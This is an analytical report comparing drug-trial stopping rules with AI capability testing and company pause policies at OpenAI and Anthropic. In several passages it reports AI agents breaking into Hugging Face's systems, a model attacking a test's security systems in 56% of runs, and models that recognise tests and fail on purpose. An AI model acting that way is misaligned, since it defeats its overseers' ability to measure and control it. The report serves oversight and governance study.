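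Biotrial gave the next doses ten and a half hours after the man arrived at the hospital, without first finding out how he was. His condition was worrying all night. At 5:12 am he scored 14 on the Glasgow scale of consciousness, where 15 is fully alert. By 7:30 am the hospital had called back its junior neurologist and was asking for an urgent brain scan, and by 9:56 am his score had fallen to 8. One of Biotrial's staff told the inspectors that "nobody asked themselves the question" (in translation). Staff also said that they had expected him to return and that the hospital had not called.

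It is unclear whether the sixth dose changed the outcome for anyone. The other participants had already taken five doses, and one of them had felt unwell since 8 January but did not tell the doctors until the Tuesday evening. The cause of the reaction was still unknown when the inspectors reported in May.

D'Autume and Duhamel found three major failings. Biotrial had continued dosing without checking on the man in hospital, it had not told the other volunteers about his condition or asked whether they still consented, and both Biotrial and BIAL had been slow to inform the regulator. Biotrial replied that no rule required it to seek news, that the hospital's doctors should have called, and that nobody had yet shown that the drug was to blame. The rules did not spell out such a duty, but Biotrial's own letter to the hospital on Sunday evening had mentioned a possible link with the drug. That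 was surely reason enough to telephone before giving more of the drug to healthy people.

The trial's written plan required BIAL and Biotrial to suspend dose increases if at least four of the eight people in a group had similar reactions to the drug that were severe enough to prevent normal activities. Since two of the eight were on placebo, this meant at least four of the six who received the drug. The plan did not specify what to do if one volunteer went to hospital, or when to stop dosing within a group. Biotrial had many written procedures, but the inspectors found none for this situation.

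The delay in telling the regulator also had a partial excuse. French law required sponsors to report a "new fact" affecting safety without delay, but allowed up to seven days for an unexpected life-threatening reaction. Biotrial followed the seven-day limit, arguing that it had stopped the dosing as a precaution and not as a safety measure. The inspectors rejected this distinction. The urgent report came 92 hours after the call for an ambulance. By then, four volunteers were in hospital, and the regulator had lost days in which it could have warned anyone testing similar drugs.

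The inspectors thought it would have been practically impossible to get an independent committee's advice before the 8 am doses on the Monday. A committee might have helped earlier, for instance by insisting on longer gaps between groups.

### Staged dosing and automatic halts

The European Medicines Agency first issued guidance on these trials in 2007 and revised it after the Rennes trial. EMA's revised *Guideline on strategies to identify and mitigate risks for first-in-human and early* (2017) took effect in February 2018. It builds waiting into the trial schedule, so that safety depends less on somebody noticing a problem and persuading others to act.

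In every group, one person should normally receive the drug first. If the trial uses a placebo, a second person can take the placebo at the same time, which preserves the blinding while ensuring that someone under observation has taken the drug. Staff then wait for a period that depends on how the drug behaves and how uncertain they are about it. They review the results before treating the rest of the group. A sponsor that wants to skip this precaution must give a scientific reason.

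Reviewers examine the data again before each increase in dose. The sponsor should look at the results from all the earlier groups, including problems that emerged after the last decision, and increase the dose in smaller steps where it cannot predict the drug's behaviour well. The reviewers must put their conclusions in writing before the trial moves on. The trial plan can allow them to take longer if they find something worrying, but shortening the review always requires a formal amendment.

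The plan should also contain unambiguous rules for stopping dosing immediately. In healthy volunteers, dosing should stop after one serious reaction, such as one that threatens life or requires a hospital stay, if the drug is at least a possible cause. It should also stop after two severe but less dangerous reactions in the same group, even if they affect different parts of the body. The sponsor should normally also limit the amount of drug in the blood and apply that limit to the person with the highest level, since an average could hide one person in danger. Dosing can restart if a review reaches a conclusion that the plan provided for. Otherwise, the sponsor needs to amend the plan first.

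In London, treating one person first and waiting two hours would probably have protected the others. In Rennes, the first alarming signs appeared on the fifth day of dosing, so a volunteer who started a day ahead of the others would have given only a day's warning, and one who took a single dose might have given none. The automatic halt would have mattered more there. Once Biotrial's doctors had sent a man to hospital and written that the drug might be responsible, it would have stopped the Monday doses unless somebody decided to continue.

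### Stop unless cleared, or continue unless stopped

A large trial with a monitoring committee normally continues unless the committee recommends stopping and the sponsor agrees. Patients therefore keep receiving the treatment if the data are late, the members cannot meet, or nobody passes on a message. A first-in-human trial under the European guideline instead stops at certain points and continues only after somebody has cleared it, so late data or a missed message delays the next dose.

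In March 2016 the French health ministry told sponsors to suspend a first-in-human trial immediately whenever a serious reaction put a volunteer in hospital, and to inform the regulator at once. The sponsor then had to produce good enough evidence for resuming. The inspectors D'Autume and Duhamel described this as a reversal of perspective. They treated any hospital stay by a healthy volunteer as grounds for suspension, even one that might turn out to be due to a traffic accident. That is stricter than the European rule, which applies only if the drug is a possible cause. The difference matters because the people running the trial are usually the first to judge the cause, and Biotrial later played down a link that its own doctors had raised.

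Stopping by default does little harm when false alarms are rare. Suppose that one healthy volunteer in 1,000 would need hospital treatment for reasons unrelated to the drug during ten days of dosing. A group of eight would then have a 0.8% chance of a needless halt. The same rule would be unworkable in the invented heart trial, where it would have forced a halt after each of the 100 deaths. Halting that trial may also deprive patients of a treatment that works, a risk healthy volunteers don't face.

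An AI developer that keeps training a model while its staff investigate a strange test result is following the monitoring committee's default, whether or not anyone chose it. The case for pausing training during the investigation is strongest when a single result is hard to explain as harmless and the harm could spread before the next meeting. It is weaker for noisy tests that often raise false alarms.

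Somebody must also have the power to lift a halt. D'Autume and Duhamel considered giving it to the regulator, which would protect volunteers well but slow everything down. They also considered requiring an independent committee's approval, but thought this hard to reconcile with a quick restart. They preferred to let the sponsor and investigator restart the trial, provided they documented their reasons and told the regulator immediately so that it could step in. This leaves the decision with the people who have most to gain from resuming. The European guideline does little to change this because it only asks sponsors to consider including outside experts in the group that reviews the data.

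In its 2024 draft guidance, the FDA also says that convening a committee to review interim data may be "impractical and of little value" if a trial enrols people quickly and follows them only briefly. Where a sponsor considers independent oversight essential, the agency suggests either planning pauses, for instance before each dose increase, so that a committee has time to meet, or having one or more independent monitors review the data quickly.

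A planned pause suits a danger that appears between one dose level and the next, while a monitor is more useful when something goes wrong at night or on a weekend. In Rennes, a monitor on call could have spoken to the hospital before 8 am. In London, even a monitor on call would have been too slow without a gap between doses. One person also has a narrower range of expertise than a committee, which is a serious weakness when the problem is unexpected. An automatic halt makes this easier to manage, because it stops the next dose before the monitor has to understand the problem, and the monitor can consult other specialists before agreeing to resume.

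## Measurements of unexpected capability jumps in AI models

The automatic halt in a first-in-human trial depends on an event that anyone can recognise, such as a volunteer going to hospital, but AI developers have to rely mostly on test scores. Researchers can predict fairly well how much models will improve on average, but they often can't predict when a particular ability will appear. By 2026 the best models had also become too capable for some of the tests meant to measure them.

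### The dispute over emergent abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) lists dozens of abilities that large models had and smaller ones lacked. It calls these abilities emergent and argues that nobody could have predicted them by extending the trend from smaller models. For instance, small versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 got almost no three-digit sums right, but performance rose sharply at 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). On a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, even the largest GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, did no better than guessing. Its developers suspected a flaw in the model's design, but Google later beat chance on the same test with a 540-billion-parameter model of similar design.

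In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo attributed apparent jumps in capability, known as emergent abilities, to the way tests are scored. Suppose an answer has five digits, and a model gets each one right with probability p. If the test gives credit only for a complete answer, the model's score is about p⁵. As p rises steadily from 50% to 70% to 90%, the score goes from 3% to 17% to 59%, which looks like a sudden jump. More than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under two all-or-nothing scoring methods. When Schaeffer and his co-authors gave GPT-3 partial credit for arithmetic, its score rose smoothly instead of jumping.

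Wei and colleagues had partly anticipated this. They found that small models improved on a finer measure while their accuracy was still at chance, but the finer measure did not predict when accuracy would rise.

Others objected to the smoother measures. One of these, the Brier score, is the squared distance between a model's stated probabilities and the right answer, so lower is better. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) points out that the score can improve when a model has learned nothing. On four-option questions with the answers spread evenly, a model that is always certain of option A scores 1.5, and one that gives each option 25% scores 0.75, although neither knows any answers. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, reports that some tasks, such as modular arithmetic and translation into the phonetic alphabet,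 still show jumps when the measure is changed.

The all-or-nothing score is often the one that matters for safety. Suppose that breaking into a computer system takes 20 steps and fails if any step fails. If a model's success rate on each step rises from 90% to 99%, its chance of completing the break-in rises from 12% to 82%. A developer that had measured the individual steps could have predicted this, while one that had counted only complete break-ins would probably have been surprised. Schaeffer and his co-authors may therefore be right about the cause of many jumps, but the jumps are no less dangerous for it.

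### Predicting abilities from smaller models

The most reliable predictions in AI are of a model's loss, which is roughly its average error in predicting the next piece of text. Loss falls smoothly as developers use more computing power in training, a pattern known as a scaling law. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of models, notes that sudden transitions in training prevent researchers from extrapolating individual capabilities in this way.

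Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement in only 18 of them (39%). In the other 28, performance got worse with scale, rose and fell, varied erratically, showed no trend or improved suddenly. The pattern also depended on the details of the experiment. Results on one commonsense test followed a clean trend in one research group's models but went up and down in another's.

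*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2025) offers an explanation of why scores on multiple-choice tests are hard to predict, based on five model families and twelve tests. A model gets a question right if it gives the correct option a higher probability than each wrong one. Predicting its score therefore requires predicting how the probabilities of particular wrong options will change as models scale, which is harder than predicting overall loss.

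Researchers at Apple reached a more optimistic conclusion. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, ran 130 experiments with models of up to 17 billion parameters and fitted a simple formula to each of twelve tests:

−log Q = A / C^α

Here Q is the model's accuracy, adjusted for guessing on multiple-choice tests, C is the training compute, and A and α are constants for the test. They then predicted the accuracy of models trained with up to 6.7 times as much compute as any model used to fit the formula. The predictions were off by 2 percentage points on average, and by 5.6 points in the worst case, a test of school mathematics.

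The two findings conflict less than they appear to. Krajewski and colleagues kept their training recipe nearly constant, and they excluded results less than 5 points above guessing when fitting their prediction formula, because such results are noisy. This exclusion is sensible, but it means the method works for abilities that have already begun to appear, and a developer can't use it to extrapolate from scores that are all zero.

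Small experiments also need more care than most researchers give them. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) found that even models with 4 million parameters follow a scaling law, but only if researchers search thoroughly for the best training settings. They could not fit a usable law with 4 or 16 combinations of settings at each model size, and needed 256 for an accurate one. Even then, small errors compounded when they extrapolated to larger models.

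Commercial developers usually change how they train their models between generations. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) cites studies in which post-training brought out latent abilities, so that models trained with similar amounts of compute differed widely in ability. In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) argued that regulators could roughly predict a model's abilities from its compute while progress came from larger pretraining runs, but can't if progress comes from letting models reason for longer.

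### Warning signs during training

Even two training runs with the same setup can differ in when, or whether, an ability appears. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, studied small public models in five sizes, with ten versions of each size that started from different random numbers. The ability to continue a repeated sequence appeared abruptly, at a different point in training for each version. All ten versions acquired it at each of the two largest sizes, but some of the smallest models never did. Larger models acquired it earlier on average. A developer therefore can't assume that an ability will appear at the same checkpoint as in an earlier run.

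Some abilities may be predictable from changes inside the model. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, trained 30 tiny language models and tracked an internal component that forms shortly before a model learns to copy repeated patterns. The component gave a median warning of 975 training steps, about 15% of the run, compared with 50 steps for the loss. Howe then tested the forecasting rule, fixed in advance, on ten new runs with a wider model and less repetitive text. The ability appeared within the predicted interval in all ten.

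Howe also tried to make the rule fail by inventing a language in which the same component was useful for something else. The rule then raised a false alarm in all ten runs where the ability could not develop. Requiring a second sign removed the false alarms. The method applies to small models and to abilities whose precursors researchers already know, but an unexpected ability usually has no known precursor.

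The alternative is to test the checkpoints more thoroughly. In *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training*, Qin, Huang and colleagues (2026) found a way to test an unfinished model as an agent by showing it the first few steps of another model's work and letting it continue. They applied this method to nine checkpoints of a model they were training. The share of software problems it solved on a single attempt rose from 10.15% to 27.30% over one stage of training, and had already reached 22.95% two thirds of the way through. A developer that tested only at the end of each stage would have seen the whole rise at once.

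Hillebrandt (2023), in *When training AI, we should escalate the frequency of capability tests*, proposed testing more often as a training run grows and stopping automatically if scores jump by more than a significance level fixed in advance. This resembles a clinical trial's stopping boundary. But the jump that Qin and colleagues measured came when they first added examples of agents at work and trained the model on longer texts, so they intended some improvement. A rule that stopped training at every jump would often interrupt training that was working. Comparing each score with a written forecast would be more useful.

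### How far off recent forecasts were

The best record of forecasts and results is for software tasks. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures a model's time horizon. This is the length of task the model has a 50% chance of completing, measured in the hours a skilled person would need to do it.

*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes a forecast made on 14 January 2026, when the record time horizon for an AI model was about five hours. Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the record would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with a likely range of 15 to 40 hours. METR soon estimated a time horizon of 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and by 5 March Cotra considered the forecast "much too conservative". The same month, METR tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and estimated its time horizon at 16 hours or more, according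 to the technology news site The Decoder.

A steady rise from 5 hours in January to 24 in December would have reached about 7 hours by the end of March, and the Mythos result was more than double that. The measurements are very uncertain, though. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, which is wide enough to be consistent with the forecast. The interval for Mythos Preview ran from 8.5 to 55 hours, and even the low end was slightly ahead of the forecast.

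Forecasters have also overestimated the pace of progress. Ryan Greenblatt writes in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) that he had seen reasonably good arguments for very fast progress, which might have meant an eight-hour time horizon by August 2025. Progress was instead perhaps 50% faster than its historical rate, with no very large jumps.

*How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?* (Donahue, 2026) predicted 16 hours for Mythos before METR's result was available, and the prediction was almost exactly right. However, it was converted from Mythos's scores on other tests, so it could be made only after the model existed. This method could still give a developer an early estimate while a slow test is running.

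Time horizons can also misrepresent the size of a jump. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results from 26 models on 228 tasks and found that extending the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A rapid early doubling may therefore be less impressive than a slower one later.

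The largest jump in a headline score came on ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test that the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026. The foundation reported in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that people could solve all of the test's environments, while leading models scored under 1%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup, according to ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). There is no well-known numerical forecast to compare with this rise, and the early scores would have been little help in making one, so it is unclear how much the rise surprised the people building the models.

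Warnings about AI models' cybersecurity capabilities were mostly given in words rather than numbers. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company first said that its Astra model "might" reach its Critical threshold for cyberattacks, then said on 1 September 2026 that it had. In tests, Astra found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. The forecast was right about the direction but gave no probability or date, so nobody can calculate its error. Nobody can calculate a forecast error for Claude Mythos either. The security company Palo Alto Networks warned that models like it were fundamentally changing cybersecurity, which is a judgement about consequences rather than a score that anyone had predicted.

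In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, published in February 2025, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues forecast that by January 2026 the best models would complete 55% of the tasks in Cybench, a cybersecurity test, with simple tools, or 66% with better ones. For a well-known software test, they forecast 54% and 87%. When they tried their method on past data from other tests, its typical error was about 10 percentage points. The choice of tools changed the software forecast by 33 points, about three times that error.

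### Why a test can miss a jump

Weak elicitation is the simplest reason for an unexpected jump in measured capability. Qin and colleagues ran the same unfinished model on the same software problems with two different scaffolds (the software that supports a model), and it solved 21.85% with one and 32.95% with the other. Another model did worse with the second scaffold, so a developer can't rely on one scaffold for every model. The same effect appeared at the top of the range in the November ARC-AGI-3 result, where Astra's score rose from 70.3% to 100% on a setup adapted to OpenAI's models.

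An accurate test can also be out of date a month later if the developer has since trained the model further or given it new tools. For example, after the rise from 10.15% to 27.30% in a single training stage, a safety assessment from the start of that stage would have understated the model's abilities by more than half.

Some tests are now too easy to measure the limits of a model's abilities. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures the ability to turn known security flaws into working attacks. OpenAI also worried that Astra might have seen some of the material in training. Staff therefore built a new test from 20 more recent flaws, on which Astra did much better than the company's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. During this test, Astra also found and used two previously unknown flaws.

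METR has a similar problem. In January METR (2026) enlarged its collection to 228 tasks, but only 31 of them would take a person eight hours or more. If a model completed half of those 31, its true success rate on such tasks could plausibly be anywhere from 32% to 68%. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reported that the capabilities relevant to AI research were also "getting harder to measure".

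The remaining reason is that a model may recognise a test and behave differently in it. OpenAI built a simulated version of a cyber test in which a model could cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried this in 56% of runs, and Astra never did. OpenAI had trained Astra to respect such limits, so this may well be a real improvement. But a model that had recognised the trap would also have scored zero, so the score alone can't show which explanation is right. In a test of ability, a model that recognises the test could fail on purpose.

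### Thresholds that nobody can measure

A capability threshold is useful only if testers can tell when a model has crossed it. A model reaches OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement if it amounts to a superhuman research scientist, or if it speeds up the development of new model generations fivefold for several months.

Critics say neither condition is measurable as written. OpenAI's framework has no test for a superhuman researcher and does not define a generation's worth of improvement or "several" months. The second condition would also be met very late, since six months at five times the normal speed amounts to two and a half years of ordinary progress before the threshold applies.

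One suggested replacement is to stop when an independent body finds that a model's time horizon has reached two months. This rule is much clearer, but two months of full-time work is about 340 hours, and METR was already struggling to measure time horizons of 16 hours. Somebody would have to build and check a large set of very long tasks before the rule could be used.

The Critical threshold for cyberattacks is easier to apply than the one for self-improvement. It requires a model to find unknown flaws and develop working attacks on "many" well-protected systems without human help. The meaning of "many" is open to argument, but an expert can check whether an attack works. A monitoring committee could have reviewed the evidence on Astra against that definition. For self-improvement, the committee would first have to write its own definition, ideally before seeing the results.

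### What a committee could learn from these data

Unlike randomised trials, most capability tests have no control group. A test of whether a model can break into a particular computer doesn't need one, because a successful break-in shows that it can. But without a control group, it is hard to measure how much a model helps people to do something, since some of them would have succeeded without the model.

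AI researchers can run randomised comparisons for that second question. METR's pilot study, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), gave people eight hours to make the same piece of software run faster and randomly assigned them to one of two Claude models, much as a clinical trial assigns patients to treatments. Those using the newer model, Fable 5, took about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. But the study compared two models on one task, so it can't show how much either model adds to unaided work.

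Larger studies of how much AI models help people with dangerous tasks can take months, and new models come out much faster than that. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) suggests using past studies to estimate how ordinary test scores relate to the help people get. It suggests running a new study only as a spot check or when the estimated help from a new model passes a preset level. A committee could set that level in its charter. The estimate would be least reliable for a model unlike its predecessors, which is when a warning is most needed.

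A drug also stays the same throughout a trial, so each month's results add to the last, whereas an AI model changes during testing. METR (2026) published a summary of its tests of Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, but its observations dated from 23 September and concerned an early version. METR found the model "a substantial step above" an earlier one, Fable 5.1, on tasks with checkable answers. It relied partly on information from Anthropic, which could also review and edit the summary before METR approved it. A monitoring committee would need to know which version each result came from and what the developer had changed since.

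The hardest difference to overcome is that trials usually count outcomes everyone accepts as important, such as deaths, while AI test scores are indirect measures. They resemble the extra heartbeats in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, which doctors had assumed were a good guide to survival. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on actual tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the standard the group expects of an employee, including the two that scored highest on its own capabilities index. A high score can therefore overstate what a model will do in practice, while poor elicitation can produce a score that understates it.

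A committee could still use these data to check whether a score was well above a written forecast and whether the test had become too easy. Because repeated testing produces false alarms, the committee could also ask for a repeat on fresh tasks. It could not work out from scores alone how likely the model was to cause harm, and it should be especially cautious about concluding from a low score that the model lacks an ability. If staff have put little effort into elicitation, the committee should ask for better tests, and the developer needs to decide beforehand whether work continues while they run.

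## Who can pause AI work under company policies and laws

In a drug trial, the monitoring committee advises, the sponsor decides, and a regulator can stop the trial if it disagrees with the sponsor. AI companies also have groups that advise and executives who decide, but they mostly lack a regulator that can overrule the executives. US state laws on advanced AI mainly require developers to publish a safety policy, follow it and report certain incidents. Whether anyone pauses work after an unexpected capability appears therefore depends largely on what the company has promised in its own policy and who can enforce that promise.

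### What the frontier safety frameworks promise

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares twelve companies' frontier safety frameworks as of December 2025. Six companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and G42) had set conditions for halting both the development and release of a model. Amazon, xAI and Naver had set conditions only for halting release, Magic and NVIDIA had set them only for halting development, and Cohere had set none.

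Some of these promises are firmer than others. Meta promised to stop developing a model that reached its critical threshold if the company could not reduce the risk. At Amazon, the team developing a model adds safeguards once tests show that the model has crossed a threshold. xAI lists thresholds and procedures that it "may utilize". Only seven of the twelve companies promised thorough elicitation. Without it, a dangerous model can score below the threshold.

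Google DeepMind has thresholds for weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, AI research and misalignment (a model acting against its developer's intentions). Under its February 2025 framework, when a model came close to a threshold, internal councils such as the company's AGI Safety Council reviewed the response plan. The company also said it aimed to inform governments if a model posed a serious, unaddressed risk to the public. Because the councils are part of Google, they are more like a sponsor reviewing its own trial than a data monitoring committee.

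### OpenAI's advisers and executives

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes how evidence should reach decision-makers. Before OpenAI releases a model that might cross a new threshold, staff run automated tests and compile the results in a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, which is made up of company leaders from different departments. The group judges whether the model has crossed a threshold, and it can ask for slower and more thorough tests, such as laboratory studies by outsiders. It then recommends what to do. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive chooses, makes the final decision and can accept any remaining risk.

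Like a monitoring committee, OpenAI's advisory group only advises. But the company's leaders appoint its members and chair for one-year terms and decide whom to reappoint. They can also act without consulting the group, which OpenAI says has no ability to "filibuster". A trial sponsor can overrule its committee too, but it usually knows less than the committee does. OpenAI's leaders can read the same report as their advisers, so they may feel quite able to reach a different view.

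OpenAI's framework sets two thresholds, High and Critical, for each of three kinds of capability: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI self-improvement. A model at the High threshold needs adequate safeguards before release and tighter security during development. If a model reaches the Critical threshold, OpenAI promises to halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. It must also reduce the risk sufficiently during development, whether or not it plans to release the model.

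The April 2025 framework did not specify the Critical standard, which OpenAI expected to write before any model reached that level. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), a report by staff of two advocacy groups, OpenAI had not updated the framework by the time it judged that its Astra model had reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. The report describes the safeguards for Astra as improvised. Its writers had opposed much of OpenAI's recent restructuring, but OpenAI's own text supports them on this point. The framework was like a trial charter that sets a stopping boundary for harm but has no procedure for deciding when the trial can restart.

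OpenAI's framework applies to minor model updates that bring "unexpectedly significant increases in capability", and to powerful agents that the company uses only internally. Its coverage is weaker during training. OpenAI commits to testing a checkpoint if its forecasts and threat models suggest that the unfinished model could pose a severe risk. Unexpected capabilities are the ones that forecasts miss, so this rule works worst in the cases where testing matters most. An ability outside the framework's three categories would not trigger a halt either, however dangerous it looked.

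In an emergency, someone can ask the Safety Advisory Group to process a report urgently, and its chair should work with the leadership on an immediate response, though the framework sets no deadline. More usefully, any employee can report a suspected breach of the framework, and employees can request a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, within limits for sensitive information. An AI company doesn't need to keep results secret as a clinical trial does, and executives will find it harder to hide a bad result if many employees know about it.

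OpenAI also reserves the right to relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a model with High or Critical capabilities and weaker protections. It can do so only if the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must announce the change and remain more protective than the competitor.

### A pause within the hour

OpenAI added a much faster rule in August 2026, after its agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a monitoring system that examines a model's internal activity as the model produces each piece of output. The system passes anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which look for unauthorised access, data theft and attempts to defeat safeguards.

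OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system detecting the activity. If a model has probably violated a critical security boundary, the alert pages the safety, security and research teams. If they can't show conclusively within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. A pause could therefore come about an hour after detection.

This is the closest any company policy comes to the automatic halts in first-in-human drug trials. Doubt leads to a pause, and the staff on call decide without waiting for a committee to meet. The monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers. OpenAI requires it for reinforcement learning, for tests in which its more capable models use tools, and whenever Astra uses tools.

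But the alert responds to a model's behavior, so a new capability alone would not trigger it. If a model suddenly doubled its score on a hacking test without breaking the test's rules, that evidence would still have to go through the Safety Advisory Group.

OpenAI may extend the same default to training as a whole. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on their most advanced models. OpenAI described its proposals as early guidelines and said it was still working on a framework to codify them. Ideally, this documentation would be a safety case, a structured argument from evidence of the kind used in aviation and nuclear power. A training run would then resemble a dose increase, which goes ahead only after somebody has reviewed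 the results so far.

### The committee that can halt a release

The OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee sits above OpenAI's executives and has more formal power than any trial committee. The Foundation is a nonprofit that controls OpenAI Group PBC, the company that builds and sells OpenAI's models. When OpenAI adopted this structure in October 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware secured a series of commitments. One allows the committee to require safeguards from the company, up to halting the release of a model. Another bars the company's directors from considering shareholders' financial interests when they decide matters of safety and security.

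The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, has testified that the committee formally requested delays to models twice. However, *Not For Private Gain* raises several doubts about how well the committee could use its power in a crisis.

The committee's members are part-time board members, and there is no public evidence that anyone on the Foundation's staff works on overseeing the company. The committee has no equivalent of a trial's independent statistician. The framework gives the committee "visibility into processes" and lets it demand reports from OpenAI's leadership, but the committee has to know what to ask for. The framework sets no deadline for telling the committee about a dangerous capability. It is not publicly known whether anyone told the committee about the earlier security failures that led up to the Hugging Face break-in.

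Its independence was also limited at first. Every Foundation director except Kolter also sat on the company's board. Two directors who joined both boards in the summer of 2026 run companies that are significant OpenAI customers. Under the FDA's advice, an ongoing financial relationship like that would normally disqualify someone from a monitoring committee.

The commitments gave OpenAI a year to appoint a second director who would serve only on the Foundation's board. The OpenAI Foundation has since appointed Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who worked at OpenAI until 2021. Christiano joins the safety committee as another technical expert and will be a non-voting observer on the company's board. The appointment appears to meet the commitment. Christiano also advises the US government body that tests advanced models, but will take no part in its model evaluations or in any of its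 work involving OpenAI.

It is unclear whether the committee can stop training as well as releases. It has a contractual right to approve the company's actions on "safety and security", but OpenAI has not published the contract or explained what the phrase covers. The framework allows the board to reverse the leadership's decisions where necessary. That might well include a decision to continue training, although reversing it would achieve little if the board learned of the problem weeks later.

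### Anthropic's change of policy

Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy worked somewhat like a stopping boundary. It set capability thresholds, listed the safeguards each one required, and committed the company to halt if it could not put them in place. On 24 February, Anthropic (2026) announced a new version that dropped the commitment to pause unilaterally. The company said it wanted to reinforce what had worked and make its decisions more transparent.

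Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now begins with recommendations for the whole industry. It then describes a roadmap of Anthropic's own safety goals and its Risk Reports, in which the company assesses the dangers of its models and explains why it is continuing. GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, notes in its analysis *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic can use these reports to signal that it considers the risk from the industry unacceptably high, even if it decides to proceed.

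Anthropic's main argument for the change was that if one company stops while others carry on with weaker safeguards, the least careful developers set the pace and the world may be no safer. If a competitor will release a similar model within weeks, a pause prevents less harm and the developer loses more by pausing, so justifying a pause takes stronger evidence. But every leading developer can make the same argument, and if they all do, nobody stops. The argument is also weak for dangers that arise inside a company. If a developer's agents are escaping from their test environment, a pause prevents the next break-in whatever its competitors are doing.

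The new policy relies more on scrutiny. If Anthropic's decision to continue rests partly on marginal risk (how much its model adds to the danger that other companies' models already pose), both the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report. The Trust elects a majority of the board, and its trustees may not directly hold Anthropic stock. The extra check is sensible because these are the cases in which the company has the strongest motive to persuade itself that continuing is justified.

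The February version required outside review of a Risk Report only if the model was "highly capable", which GovAI describes as a very high bar, and Anthropic judged that it had redacted the report significantly. In April, Anthropic gave the Trust the power to request an outside review and approve the reviewers, and committed to briefing the Trust regularly. This is an improvement because the company no longer decides alone when outsiders review its reasoning. However, reviewing a written report still provides less oversight than seeing the test results as they arrive.

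Anthropic has a separate policy for reporting breaches, which protects staff from retaliation. Its main policy has had five versions in less than five months, and the current one, version 3.4, took effect on 8 July (Anthropic, 2026). Frequent revision keeps a policy up to date, and OpenAI's became outdated without it. But a developer that can rewrite its policy at any time can't offer the assurance that a trial's charter does, even if every change is an improvement.

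Anthropic could still pause after dropping the commitment. In November 2026, it paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive presented the company's measures as voluntary. If the pause is voluntary, Anthropic can also choose to end it.

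### How these bodies compare with a monitoring committee

The table sets the three main bodies at OpenAI and Anthropic beside a typical data monitoring committee.

| | Data monitoring committee | OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee | Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appointment | By the sponsor, under conflict-of-interest rules | By OpenAI's leadership, for one-year terms | From the Foundation's board | Existing trustees choose new ones |
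| Pay | A fee from the sponsor | Members are OpenAI leaders | Not stated in OpenAI's framework | Trustees may not directly hold Anthropic stock |
| Access to raw results | Full results by treatment group, from an independent statistician | Reports by OpenAI's staff, and further tests on request | Reports from OpenAI's leadership, on request | Briefings from Anthropic, and outside review of Risk Reports on request |
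| Duty to be told | On a schedule in the charter | Before each release the framework covers | "Visibility into processes", with no deadline | Regular briefings since April 2026 |
| Power to stop | Recommends only | Recommends only, and the leadership can act without it | Can halt releases, but its power over training is unclear | Approves, with the board, reports that rely on marginal risk, and elects most of the board |
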